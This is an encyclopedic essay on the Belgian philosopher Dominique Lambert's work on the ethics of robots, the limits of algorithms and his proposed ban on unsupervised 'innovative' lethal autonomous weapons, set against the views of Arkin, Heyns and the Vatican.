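# Dominique Lambert on robots, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons

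## Who is Dominique Lambert, and how did a philosopher of physics come to write about robots?

Dominique Lambert, born in Namur in 1960, is a Belgian philosopher and historian of science at the University of Namur, a Catholic university in the Jesuit tradition. He holds doctorates in physics and philosophy. His best-known book is a biography of Georges Lemaître, the Belgian priest and cosmologist behind the Big Bang theory. Between 2015 and 2022 he published articles, reports and books, mostly in French, on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these texts deal with weapons. Lambert wants states to ban armed robots whose programming or learning has no human supervision. He has worked on this question with diplomats of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, and with a research centre of the French army.

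### Physics, philosophy and theology

In *Il faut maintenir l'humain au cœur des technologies*, an interview with Hayois (2020) for the Belgian magazine *L'appel*, Lambert said he became drawn to the natural sciences and mathematics at fourteen or fifteen. He chose physics because he was passionate about Einstein's relativity and the search for a single theory of all physical phenomena. Looking back, he thinks philosophical questions about the nature of things motivated the choice.

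Lambert earned all his degrees at the Université catholique de Louvain, first in theoretical physics (1984) and philosophy (1986), then doctorates in physics (1988) and philosophy (1996). Jean Ladrière directed his philosophy thesis, according to the University of Namur's staff page *Dominique Lambert*. Ladrière (1921–2007) was a logician who spent much of his career on the relation between Christian faith and scientific reason. He also wrote a 1957 book on the internal limitations of formal systems, a subject that Lambert later taught.

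Lambert became a full professor at Namur, with posts in both the science and arts faculties. His biography of Lemaître, *Un atome d'univers*, came out in 2000 and in English in 2015. Lemaître was the first to show how physics could treat a beginning of the universe, but he refused to identify that beginning with Creation in the religious sense. He understood Creation as a relation by which God sustains the world at every moment, rather than a physical event at the start of time. Lambert told Hayois that he shares this view and wants to connect science and theology without mixing them up. The European Society for the Study of Science and Theology gave him its prize in 2000, and the Royal Academy of Belgium elected him to its science section in April 2005.

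Lambert is a layman, though some descriptions call him a priest. He told Hayois that he has long belonged to the Dominican lay fraternities, groups of lay people attached to the Dominican order. A library record, IxTheo's *Lambert, Dominique 1960-*, lists his occupations as physicist, philosopher and professor. The mistake may have arisen because he has taught at the diocesan seminary in Namur and wrote a priest's biography.

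### What led from this work to machines

The most direct link is logic. In 2003–04 Lambert lectured at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome on what the University of Namur lists as the "international limitations of formal languages", evidently a slip for "internal limitations". A formal language consists of symbols and rules for combining them. The rules are so exact that a machine can apply them without understanding anything. Computer programs are written in such languages.

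Logicians found in the 1930s that these languages have "internal" limits, which follow from the rules themselves, so better hardware cannot remove them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic and has rules a machine could check also contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

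Lambert carried this subject over to robots in a long 2017 report for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, a Catholic foundation near Geneva. The report opens the volume by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi (2017), *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. Some engineers had proposed software that would compute the ethically best action for an armed robot. Lambert replies that this computation is a complex optimisation problem, and that such problems do not always have an algorithmic solution. He concedes that machines of a new kind might overcome some of these limits, and he bases the difference between people and machines more on human creativity than on logic.

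Lambert also had a predecessor in the *Revue des Questions Scientifiques*, the journal whose editorial board he coordinates and where his own first article on robots appeared. In 1950 the Dominican Dominique Dubarle published an article there on whether thinking machines exist, and Lambert quotes its answer at length in the 2017 report.

Lambert also draws on physics, most plainly in *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022), a paper for the French army centre about combat between large numbers of fast, networked machines. He warns that many interacting machines can produce collective behaviour that nobody designed. Positive feedback can amplify small disturbances that would die away in a system at equilibrium, until the whole swarm escapes control. He takes these effects from statistical mechanics, the theory of dynamical systems and nonlinear thermodynamics, which a lawyer or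 theologian writing about the same weapons would be unlikely to use as a starting point.

Lambert was also already familiar with practical ethics. He has chaired the ethics committee of a palliative care centre in Namur, and in 2000–01 he taught an ethics seminar to students of intensive and emergency care. Since 2013 he has taken part in a Namur research project on human vulnerability. In his closing essay for the 2017 volume, he writes about the need for an ethic of the responsible person who is aware of their limitations.

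### Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the Holy See

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Lambert takes this definition from a 2012 United States Department of Defense directive. It covers a drone that searches an area for tanks and destroys the ones it finds without anyone approving the strikes, but not a remotely piloted drone, because a person picks the target and fires.

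Most definitions in use are close to this one. The Croix-Rouge de Belgique (2021) describes weapons that select targets and use force against them, and calls selection and attack the "critical functions" over which humans are losing direct control. Cottier (2022), in *L'Émergence des systèmes d'armes létales autonomes (SALA) et leur nécessaire appréhension*, a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, also starts from the Red Cross definition. Naessens (2025), in a text for Belgium's defence institute, writes of weapons that act without *significant* human intervention. If an operator has two seconds to approve a target that the machine has proposed, a human has intervened, but hardly significantly, so the weapon would count as autonomous for Naessens but not under the American wording.

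States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 United Nations treaty with separate protocols, each banning or restricting one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers or incendiary bombs. A ban on LAWS could be another protocol.

International humanitarian law is the law that limits how armies may fight, whatever the reasons for the war. Lambert's paper of 2022 gives its main requirements:

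- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants from civilians and may not aim at civilians.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: those who plan an attack must take care beforehand to spare civilians, for example by checking what the target is.
- No superfluous injury: weapons may not cause suffering that serves no military purpose.

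Two further provisions apply to weapons that do not exist yet. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires every state party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Where no treaty applies, the Martens clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and the demands of the public conscience.

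Lambert reads the Martens clause as referring to natural law, a moral law that holds whether or not any state has enacted it. He therefore thinks the clause allows an ethical test of new weapons in addition to the legal one. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause binds states by itself, and someone who rejects natural law can accept the clause without accepting Lambert's interpretation.

The Holy See is the pope together with the central offices of the Church. It is a legal person in international law, distinct from the territory of Vatican City, so it can sign treaties and send diplomats. Its permanent observer mission to the United Nations in Geneva spoke at the first CCW meeting on LAWS in May 2014 and submitted texts on the subject in 2015 and 2016.

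### When and why the writing on armed robots began

Lambert's earliest dated article on robots is from 2015, but his work on the subject began somewhat earlier. He and the Paris philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier supervised Ruffo de Bonneval's doctoral thesis, *Problèmes éthiques posés par le remplacement de l'humain par des robots* (2016). The thesis examines whether a robot can be a moral agent, and what technical, legal and ethical obstacles an artificial moral agent would meet in an army. Its survey of military robots and their software runs to 2014, which suggests that the research was under way by then. Lambert's interest in the subject therefore developed at about the time the Geneva talks started.

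Lambert told Hayois that he works on the subject because he objects to technological systems that hide human responsibility and the real intentions of the people using them. He considers military technology legitimate where it can preserve peace or increase security, but he thinks peace also depends on generosity, forgiveness and sharing, which are hard to turn into algorithms. He added that working with the Holy See's mission to the UN lets him test his results against diplomatic and technical reality.

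Lambert also considered robotisation outside war. His undated Paris lecture, *From Ethics of Robotics to Ethics of Robots*, covers the robotisation of law and finance before that of war. It probably dates from 2016 or 2017, because it also discusses the draft report on robots that Mady Delvaux wrote for the European Parliament.

### The writings on robots

- 2015: "Les robots, les Hommes et la paix", *Revue des Questions Scientifiques*, 34 pages. Lambert explains here his principle that a technology must not contradict what a human person is.
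- 2017: the Caritas in Veritate report, in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's volume, with a companion piece on "augmented" soldiers.
- 2018: an article on armed robots in the *Revue d'éthique et de théologie morale*, which Prezzi (2019) summarises; it is probably the one that IxTheo lists as "Robots armés et éthique".
- 2019: *La robotique et l'intelligence artificielle*, a book that includes Lambert's account of how human intelligence differs from an algorithm.
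- 2019: Lambert and Ruffo de Bonneval, *L'intelligence artificielle*, three pages in the magazine *DSI* on whether AI is a new challenge for ethics.
- 2020: *Autonomous Weapons and Cyberconflicts*, an article on Christian ethics and new forms of war in the journal *Angelicum*.
- 2020: Ceulemans, Dewyn and colleagues, *Robotisation des armées*, a 200-page book on the military, ethical and legal issues; Lambert is one of five authors, and a French general wrote the preface.
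- 2022: the paper on high-intensity combat for the French army centre.

No known text by Lambert on robots dates from 2023 to 2026. His 2024 and 2025 papers on the University of Namur's research portal concern quantum physics, Lemaître's cosmology, the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and the relation of science to theology. His courses for 2025–26 are on cosmology and the history of science. In 2020 he told Hayois that his main field was the ethics of autonomous robots and AI in security and defence, but he seems since then to have returned to his older subjects. Every dated text in the list therefore predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and his claims about what machines cannot do refer to earlier systems.

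## Why does Lambert hold that human intelligence is more than an algorithm?

Lambert argues that an algorithm can only follow rules, while a person understands what a rule is for and can therefore set it aside or invent another. He made this argument in the 2017 report in *The Humanization of Robots* and raised the question for general readers in *La robotique et l'intelligence artificielle* (2019).

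### The 2019 book

*La robotique et l'intelligence artificielle* is volume 100 of "Que penser de… ?" ("What should we think of…?"), a series of short books from the Jesuit imprint Fidélité. Queriniana published an Italian translation, *Robotica e intelligenza artificiale*. Lambert outlines the main features of these technologies and the reasons for adopting them, then turns to the problems they raise about knowledge, ethics and human nature. In the introduction he calls the book a modest work, neither an introduction to the technologies nor a history of them.

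Lambert rejects both technophobia and "technolatry", the worship of technology. He thinks technophobia would be disastrous for humanity and technolatry could enslave it. He wants people to ask how humans differ from machines, and what is specific to human action and thought, before they hand decisions to machines they call intelligent or autonomous.

The computer scientist Isabelle Linden wrote the second annex, *Qu'est-ce que l'intelligence artificielle offre aujourd'hui ?* (2019), which divides AI into two families. Statistical methods, such as neural networks, learn from large sets of examples but reveal little about the reasons for an answer. Symbolic methods work from explicit descriptions of a problem, and their results can be explained. Linden says that both kinds of machine reason, learn and act, but that the machines of 2019 use a limited, predefined range of responses and do not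 innovate or invent. Lambert uses the word "innovate" more generously in his 2017 report.

The theological journal *Nova et Vetera* gave the book a three-page review, *La robotique et l'intelligence artificielle* (2020).

### Rules, and rules for changing rules

Lambert accepts that machines can innovate, in the sense of generating new information, new objects or new ways of producing them. One of his examples is genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter a program, test the variants against a criterion and keep the best. The final program may surprise its authors, but it results from a set procedure for making alterations and a set criterion for selecting among them. If the machine also changes the procedure, it does so by following a further rule. A machine therefore innovates only by following rules.

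Lambert concedes that people are slower than robots and have less memory. He uses "creativity" to mean the ability to step back from any set of rules and replace it. A person must understand what a rule means to break it for a good reason, and Lambert holds that no program is capable of this understanding. One hard case he mentions for robots is a fighter who is surrendering with a gun still in his hand. A rule that counts every armed person as a combatant would make him a target, but a soldier who knows why the law allows attacks on combatants can see that the reason no longer applies.

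Lambert finds the same contrast in Dubarle's 1950 article, "Existe-t-il des machines à penser ?" ("Do thinking machines exist?"). Dubarle had trained in mathematical logic. In December 1948 he had written in *Le Monde* about cybernetics, the new science of control and communication in animals and machines. He developed his ideas in discussion with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics.

Dubarle gave two reasons why a machine is not the equivalent of a mind:

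- A mind must conceive the machine before it exists, and fixes its powers and rules. Without human thought behind it, the machine's activity would be just "a bizarre play of material energy".
- Thought opens up wider possibilities than the data it starts from. A machine has symbolic power only by delegation, much as words on a page have meaning only because people use them.

The first reason is weak, because we can't tell what a thing can do just from the fact that somebody designed it. Catholics believe that God designed human beings and gave them their powers, yet they do not conclude that people cannot think. Lambert himself says that this argument is incomplete without the second.

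Lambert's second reason depends heavily on the word "rule". Alan Turing, also writing in 1950, distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, such as the natural laws that govern a body. A driver who goes through a red light to let an ambulance pass breaks a rule of conduct, but her brain cells still obey the laws of physics. Similarly, a neural network's arithmetic never varies, yet its output can depart from its instructions or from the conventions of a genre. So showing that a machine's circuits follow rules does not show that the machine must follow every rule of conduct. Lambert still needs his claim that a machine cannot grasp what a rule means, which he asserts more than he argues for.

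Lambert also denies that successful imitation would prove him wrong. A machine passes the Turing test if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. Researchers have proposed broader versions, and Linden mentions a "Gift Test" of whether a machine can keep pleasing a person. Lambert replies that a machine that passed every such test would still be an imitation of a human being. This is true, but a machine could think without being human.

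### Ethics written as software

Lambert calls the ethical software that Ronald Arkin and other engineers have proposed for armed robots an algorithmic pseudo-ethics.

A programmer must first choose which ethic to program. Lambert argues that its concepts must be quantifiable, which he thinks in practice means utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of well-being over suffering. He cites the Belgian AI specialist Hugues Bersini, who considers this inevitable because software has to choose between options with measurable effects. Lambert objects that well-being means different things to different groups, and that it is far from obvious how to quantify human lives. Consequences also have no natural end, so the programmer has to decide how far into the future to calculate them.

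The claim that only utilitarianism fits an algorithm is too strong. A program can treat "do not attack a hospital" as an absolute limit without adding up well-being. Logicians have also built formal systems for reasoning about duties and permissions, as Lambert mentions. It is harder to recognise that a building is a hospital, and to judge whether it has lost its legal protection because of the fighters inside.

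Lambert's point about risk is stronger. Suppose a program uses a mathematical model and its assumptions to estimate a 3 per cent chance that a vehicle is carrying civilians. That estimate does not determine whether the risk is acceptable. A programmer can set a limit of 1 per cent, and the machine will apply it reliably. A formula could even derive the limit from the value of a life and the value of the target, but someone would still have to choose those values. Lambert worries that people who see only the machine's output will forget that anyone made this choice.

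Engineers could instead let the machine learn its principles from examples. Lambert asks in which environments it should learn, for how long and from which teacher. A machine that learns from what people usually do learns an average, and he notes that systems exposed to racist and warlike talk soon reproduced it. A teacher could use the principles of bioethics (do good, do no harm, be fair), but Lambert thinks the teacher would have to rank them and measure how far each action satisfies them. Language models have weakened this last objection, since they can discuss a conflict between avoiding harm and being fair in ordinary words without anyone measuring either, but somebody still has to choose the examples and the teacher.

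Lambert's final objection concerns applying general rules to particular cases. A judge has to decide what kind of case the facts present, and Lambert holds that formal logic cannot do this alone. Sometimes the judge must depart from the letter of a law to save its spirit. This takes prudential judgement, Aristotle's name for deciding well in a particular case that general rules do not settle. Lambert also quotes the French jurist Mireille Delmas-Marty, for whom justice requires doubt, because a court sometimes declines to punish, or even gives up judging to make room for forgiveness.

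Other writers have reached similar views from different starting points. Schieman (2022), writing at the US Military Academy, argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following the laws of war is harder than it looks, because the rules are of different kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning that no single rule can contain. Schieman treats this as an ambitious research agenda, so better systems might gradually overcome the difficulty, whereas Lambert sees a limit in principle. Fermanian and Rak (2025) also see a limit in principle in *Mettre l'Intelligence Artificielle à sa juste place*, an editorial in the Catholic journal *Communio*. They call prudence foreign to machines and quote an early article by Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, on the machine's inability to make a new moral decision in new circumstances.

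### The engineer and the railway switch

Lambert argues that there may be no algorithm for finding the ethically best action. In support, he cites a thought experiment from *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014).

An engineer who once tried to cause a railway accident has written the software for a new switch. She claims to have repented and hands over the complete source code. A robot must decide whether to release her. It should do so if her software never sends a train onto a track where people are working, whatever signals the switch receives, and otherwise keep her in custody. The code determines the right answer, but no algorithm can find it in every such case.

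The proof starts from Turing's 1936 result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program stops on a given input. Suppose that a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program as input and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own code. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D receives its own code, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

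Englert and colleagues then turn this into a problem about the switch. For any program B and input y, they consider switch software that receives a signal of length n, runs B on y for n steps, and sends the train onto the closed track only if B has stopped by then. This software always finishes, in a time roughly proportional to n. Some signal will cause an accident if and only if B eventually stops on y. A robot that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

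The robot could still test longer and longer signals, and it will eventually find the fatal one if the software is malicious. But if the software is harmless, the search may never end, and an innocent engineer may stay in custody forever.

None of this shows that a human guard would do better, and Englert and colleagues expressly make no claim about human agents. A guard who checks code by a fixed method is carrying out an algorithm and has the same limit. People would avoid that limit only if they had some insight that no algorithm could reproduce. Turing pointed out in 1950 that nobody had proved that people have such insight, and nobody has since. In Lambert's book, Linden writes that both human and artificial intelligence have limits. Lambert also says that neither machines nor people have an automatic rule for resolving moral dilemmas.

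In an essay from the University of Cambridge, Passamonti (2024) argues that machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up cannot replicate human moral reasoning because of the halting problem. But the halting problem does not concern how people reason, so this conclusion needs separate evidence that people are free of the same limit.

The theorem also concerns only the worst case. It shows that no method can be right about every possible program, but Englert and colleagues leave open how often the hard cases would arise. They recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. An honest engineer could then earn her release by writing software that she can prove safe. They also warn that a government could misuse their result to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable exception.

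### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test Lambert's main argument, which is based on creativity, because solving an old problem often requires an idea that no standard method supplies.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, states roughly that if a transformation of space given by polynomials stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial transformation can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the conjecture in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

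In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI released the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026).

These results make it hard to maintain Dubarle's view that a machine cannot truly invent, if inventing means finding something new and important that a blind search would have missed. Linden's remark that machines do not invent is also out of date, though she was speaking only of the machines of 2019.

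Lambert could reply that both results lie within existing mathematics. A proof in Lean follows from rules that people fixed in advance, so the machine innovated without being creative in his sense. But proofs by human mathematicians also follow from accepted axioms. If work within existing rules is not creative, then Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was not creative either. Lambert would have to reserve creativity for rarer achievements, such as founding a new branch of mathematics, and most people never do anything like that. Fermanian and Rak concede this when they write that people who believe they are creating are often only "compiling". Lambert's best remaining evidence is that mathematicians posed both problems, so the results do not show whether a machine would choose good problems by itself.

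### Understanding and responsibility

The claim that machines do not understand what they produce is harder to test. Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does, reject this claim. On their view, a system understands a rule, whatever the system is made of, if it can apply the rule to new cases, explain it and notice when following it would defeat its purpose.

Lambert and functionalists disagree about whether a computer that simulates understanding actually understands. Lambert treats understanding like a storm, which a computer can simulate without making anything wet, while functionalists treat it like addition, where simulating the process is doing it.

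The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for Lambert's side in 1980. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them. Functionalists reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that any understanding would belong to the whole. The proofs of 2026 do not settle this disagreement, since both sides can accept that a machine found a correct proof and still disagree about whether the machine understood it.

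Following Aristotle, Lambert holds that people are responsible for their acts because they originate them and can answer for them. Skill at mathematics is no evidence that a machine could be responsible in this way, just as a strong chess program is no more accountable than a weak one. A functionalist may still think that a future machine could be.

### The Vatican's note of January 2025

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, agrees with Lambert on several points. It objects to defining intelligence by a system's responses regardless of how the system generates them, as in the Turing test. It treats semantic understanding and creativity as distinctly human, and holds that only people can exercise prudence and bear moral responsibility. It also calls AI a product of human intelligence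 rather than an artificial form of it, which is close to Dubarle's view of the machine as an extension of human thought. Catholic writers have long drawn such ideas from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, so these similarities are not evidence that Lambert influenced the note.

The Vatican concedes more than Lambert about what machines can produce. It accepts that AI can make new artefacts with a speed and skill that often rival or surpass those of humans, and that it can find solutions its programmers did not foresee. But it argues that human intelligence differs because it develops through a body, emotions, relationships and a personal history, while AI has only data, including records of other people's experiences. The mathematical results of 2026 barely weaken this argument, because it does not depend on there being a task that machines cannot do. A functionalist would still ask why understanding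 should need a body. The argument also fits robots, Lambert's own subject, less well, because they have sensors and act on their surroundings.

The Vatican also holds that human dignity does not depend on skills or achievements, so an unborn child or an unconscious person has it in full, though neither can step outside a set of rules. Lambert's view allows for this, since he writes that acts reveal a person but that the person is more than those acts. If so, a machine that outdid people at every task would not diminish human dignity. But Lambert's objection to letting machines decide whom to kill would then have to rest more on responsibility than on creativity.

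## Which armed robots does Lambert want banned, and why?

Lambert wants to ban armed robots that he calls "innovative", meaning that no human supervises their programming or learning. It is less clear whether he would also ban a weapon that seeks out targets on its own but follows a fixed program. His reasons concern human responsibility more than the limits of machine intelligence, and most of them apply to more weapons than the ban covers.

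### Four processes and four kinds of robot

For Lambert, a robot has sensors, processors and parts that act on its surroundings, and it can work at least partly without a human. He also assumes that a physical robot can return from its mission, so a cruise missile does not count as one. Taken literally, this would also exclude drones that search for a target and then crash into it, but none of his arguments depends on whether the machine returns.

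Lambert asks whether a human takes part in each of four processes:

- Programming: writing or changing the machine's instructions.
- Piloting: controlling its movements and actions as they happen.
- Supervision of piloting: watching a machine that steers itself, with the power to correct or stop it.
- Learning: directing what the machine learns, if it learns at all.

A robot is *controlled* if humans do all of this. It is *supervised* if it pilots itself but a human can step in, and *autonomous* if nobody can. It is *innovative* if humans do not supervise its programming or its learning. Some innovative robots are supervised and others are autonomous, so they are not a separate group.

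| Kind of robot | Who pilots it? | Can a human step in? | Do humans control programming and learning? | Innovative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Human | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strongly supervised | Machine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weakly supervised | Machine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weakly autonomous | Machine | No | Yes | No |
| Strongly autonomous | Machine | No | No | Yes |

A remotely piloted drone is a controlled robot, and Lambert put most of the military drones of 2017 in this group.

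Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy tanks in a ten-kilometre square of desert. Engineers wrote and tested its program beforehand, and it has no radio link, so nobody can call it back. But people chose the area, the type of target and the time at which the drone must break off. Lambert calls this indirect supervision, and the drone is weakly autonomous. He compares such machines to a coin, because nobody can predict the next toss even though the possible results and their probabilities are known.

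A swarm that retrains itself in flight is innovative, even if an operator can abort the attack. She can stop a behaviour once she has seen it, but this does not help her or the engineers predict what the swarm may do next.

The classification depends little on how targets are chosen. If software lists hundreds of targets a day and a person fires at each one from a remotely piloted drone, the drone still counts as a controlled robot, even if that person knows very little about the list.

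### What the ban would cover

Lambert concludes that states should prohibit the development of innovative armed robots, including swarms, in all cases. He also wants soldiers on policing operations to avoid innovative robots with tasers or tear gas, because an unpredictable machine can injure people even if it doesn't kill them. He would not restrict civilian research, and gives the example of an aircraft that takes control when its pilots collapse.

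He is less clear about the desert drone. In one sentence he asks states to consider prohibiting research on armed robots that humans neither pilot nor supervise "and for which" humans have given up control of programming or learning. The "and" means that a robot must meet both conditions, and the drone meets only one. But this sentence can't be the whole proposal, because it wouldn't cover the swarm either, which has a supervisor.

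Other passages suggest a wider ban. Lambert holds that significant human supervision must be at least strong supervision, which requires someone who can step in. He also writes that people cannot delegate vital decisions about human beings to objects, and LAWS contradict this requirement. The desert drone is a LAWS under the American definition he uses. But he also says that autonomy as such is not the problem, and that law and ethics must take account of robots that are weakly autonomous but not innovative. In his 2022 paper, Lambert accepts robotic systems for purely defensive purposes, provided that military and political intentions limit everything they may do.

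These passages are most consistent if Lambert wants an absolute ban on innovative weapons and a strong presumption against other LAWS, with some allowance for defence. But he never states it that way, and a diplomat could quote him to support either a narrow ban or a wide one.

### A neural network that no longer learns

Many modern weapons would recognise their targets with a neural network. Engineers train it on images they have chosen, test it, and then freeze it, so that it learns nothing more in the field. By Lambert's definition a weapon with such a network is not innovative, because humans supervised the learning. If engineers retrain the network between missions and check each new version, they still supervise it. ("Unsupervised learning" means something else to engineers, namely learning from examples without labels. People may still control that process closely.)

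But Lambert worries about learning because people lose their knowledge of what the machine can do. He assumes that whoever controls the learning keeps this knowledge, which is often false with neural networks. Unlike the odds of a coin toss, which are the same on every throw, a network's error rate depends on the images it is given. Engineers may find that it mistakes 2 per cent of lorries for tanks in their test images and still know little about how often it will err in snow, or when a lorry carries pipes on its roof.

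The ban as Lambert words it therefore does not cover a frozen network, but his main objection partly applies to one. Engineers can reduce the problem by setting limits outside the network, such as a geographical boundary that no output can override. They would then know the limits of what the weapon can do, but not how often it will select the wrong target within those limits.

### The case against these weapons

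Lambert fears first that an innovative weapon will leave its area or pursue goals that its commanders never chose. It might learn that attacking civilians brings a military advantage. He thinks no responsible leader would take this risk with a weapon, just as he considers it irresponsible to rely on troops whose poor training makes them unreliable. But he expects that the fear of a mass robotic attack could tempt states to build such weapons anyway, so a treaty may still be needed.

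He also argues that autonomous weapons put a "technological screen" between a decision and its effects. After a strike that kills civilians, a government can blame a malfunction, call for one expert report after another and drag out the trial until nobody is convicted. A group may also use robots for an attack it would not have dared to carry out directly. Lambert accepts that whoever orders a crime through an intermediary is in principle still guilty of it, but he argues that responsibility becomes hard to establish in practice, especially when many connected machines contributed to the result. This is a good reason to require records and named commanders, but it supports a ban only if such measures fail.

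Supervision can also be an illusion, because a supervisor can only watch the damage if the machine acts within a fraction of a second. Lambert therefore urges great caution even with supervised robots. Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre, whose thesis he co-supervised (she then published as Ruffo de Bonneval), goes further. She told Legros (2026), in *L'usage d'armes létales pilotées par l'IA*, an interview for *Le Monde*, that a last-moment veto is not enough. Systems that produce many targets leave people little time to tell civilians from soldiers, so operators must be able to check the data beforehand and must understand the algorithms. Her requirements cover the case that Lambert's classification misses, in which software chooses the target and a person fires.

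Lambert expects robots to shift the harm of war onto civilians. An army that risks no soldiers provokes a desire for revenge, which its enemies can satisfy most easily by attacking civilians. The weaker side will also hide its military installations near hospitals and homes. He doubts that two robot armies would fight only each other, because each side would look for the other's weak point, which is always human life. He draws partly on studies of American drone strikes in Pakistan, where people lived in fear of the aircraft above them. Human pilots flew those drones, however, so this argument applies to remote warfare in general.

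Finally, Lambert warns that armed robots could proliferate, since many engineering teams could build them and hackers could divert them. He rejects the idea that a technology is neutral until someone misuses it. A small drone that can cross a border unnoticed tempts a government to send it, and he thinks it is wrong to knowingly create such a temptation. A treaty would slow proliferation among states that obey it, but would do much less to stop groups from assembling weapons from commercial parts.

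### The person behind the action

Lambert thinks peace takes more than obeying the law of war, so he bases his case on an account of the human person.

Lambert takes his idea that conscious and voluntary acts reveal a person from *The Acting Person*, by the philosopher Karol Wojtyła (later Pope John Paul II). When an innovative robot kills, a government may present the killing as part of a human action, but no human decided on that particular death. Lambert says this empties the action of its human content. He thinks something similar happens when a commander does make the decision but uses a machine to avoid answering for it.

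Lambert also believes that people are made for fraternal relationships. He draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics begins when another person's face interrupts our self-absorption and makes us responsible for them. A system of rules can only sort people into categories such as "combatant". Lambert takes from Paul Ricœur the idea that forgiveness is a gift that exceeds what anyone owes. Justice matches a penalty to a crime, but forgiveness does not follow this logic, and Lambert concludes that no law or algorithm can produce it. Even in war, he wants to leave room for a soldier to be moved by an enemy's suffering.

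An artillery crew does not see its victims' faces either, so Lambert's appeal to fraternity is an objection to much of modern warfare and does not distinguish innovative weapons from others.

Lambert sums up his position in the principle of anthropological consistency, which he earlier called "anthropological non-contradiction". Under this principle, people should act and use technologies only in ways that remain compatible, continuously and in the long term, with our definition of a human person, in body and spirit, with strengths and limitations. Developing a technology to serve people would be contradictory if it diminished them. Lambert offers this principle to nations with different philosophies, but they will draw the same conclusions from it only if they agree on what a person is. Someone who thinks humans should redesign themselves could accept its wording and still reject his conclusions.

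Lambert applies the principle to soldiers as well as weapons. He welcomes exoskeletons for disabled people and tolerates a pilot taking a drug once to keep an aircraft safe, but he opposes implants or drugs that would let a superior control a soldier like a "cyber puppet". He thinks augmentations should be reversible and soldiers should have a right to refuse them. The same concern leads him to oppose legal personality for robots, which the European Parliament proposed to study in February 2017 as a way to make robots liable for damage. Lambert follows Kant's distinction between a person, who can answer for acts, and a thing, which cannot, and he fears that an "electronic person" would hide the humans responsible. Companies are already legal persons, and this need not hide the people responsible, though courts sometimes struggle to reach the people behind a company.

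### Why Lambert compares robots with napalm

Many opponents of autonomous weapons argue that being killed by a machine violates the victim's dignity. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, held that a machine that decides to kill treats its victim as an object. Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit, argued on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog in August 2026 that no machine should decide the death of a human being.

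Lambert agrees that machines should not make such decisions, but he objects mainly to attackers wanting the killing done without doing it themselves, rather than to the indignity of the victim's death. He writes that a pilot who drops napalm from low altitude respects human dignity as little as an attack with innovative LAWS does. If the wrong lay only in how the victim dies, a human decision would not make the napalm better, and a precise robot might be preferable.

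This avoids a weakness in the dignity argument, since it is far from obvious that victims would rather be burned by a person than shot by a machine. But it also leaves Lambert with a weaker objection to a commander who sends out the desert drone, knows its error rate and publicly accepts responsibility for every death. Lambert does not fully separate the two arguments. Elsewhere in the report, he objects that a machine reduces each human being to a set of numbers, which is close to what Heyns says.

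### Arkin's robots without fear or hatred

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin believes that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he writes that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain." Soldiers still kill civilians out of fear, revenge or frustration, despite some 150 years of humanitarian law.

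A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until a target is confirmed. It need not feel anger, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person. It might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin thinks this tendency contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots that accompany soldiers could also report crimes the soldiers commit.

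Arkin had tested only a prototype in simulation, and expected the research to take a long time. Arkin (2015) would limit the robots to narrow tasks such as guarding a perimeter or countering snipers, mainly in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. They would work alongside soldiers, and a human could override them. He supports a moratorium until research shows whether they can protect civilians, and would accept a ban if they cannot.

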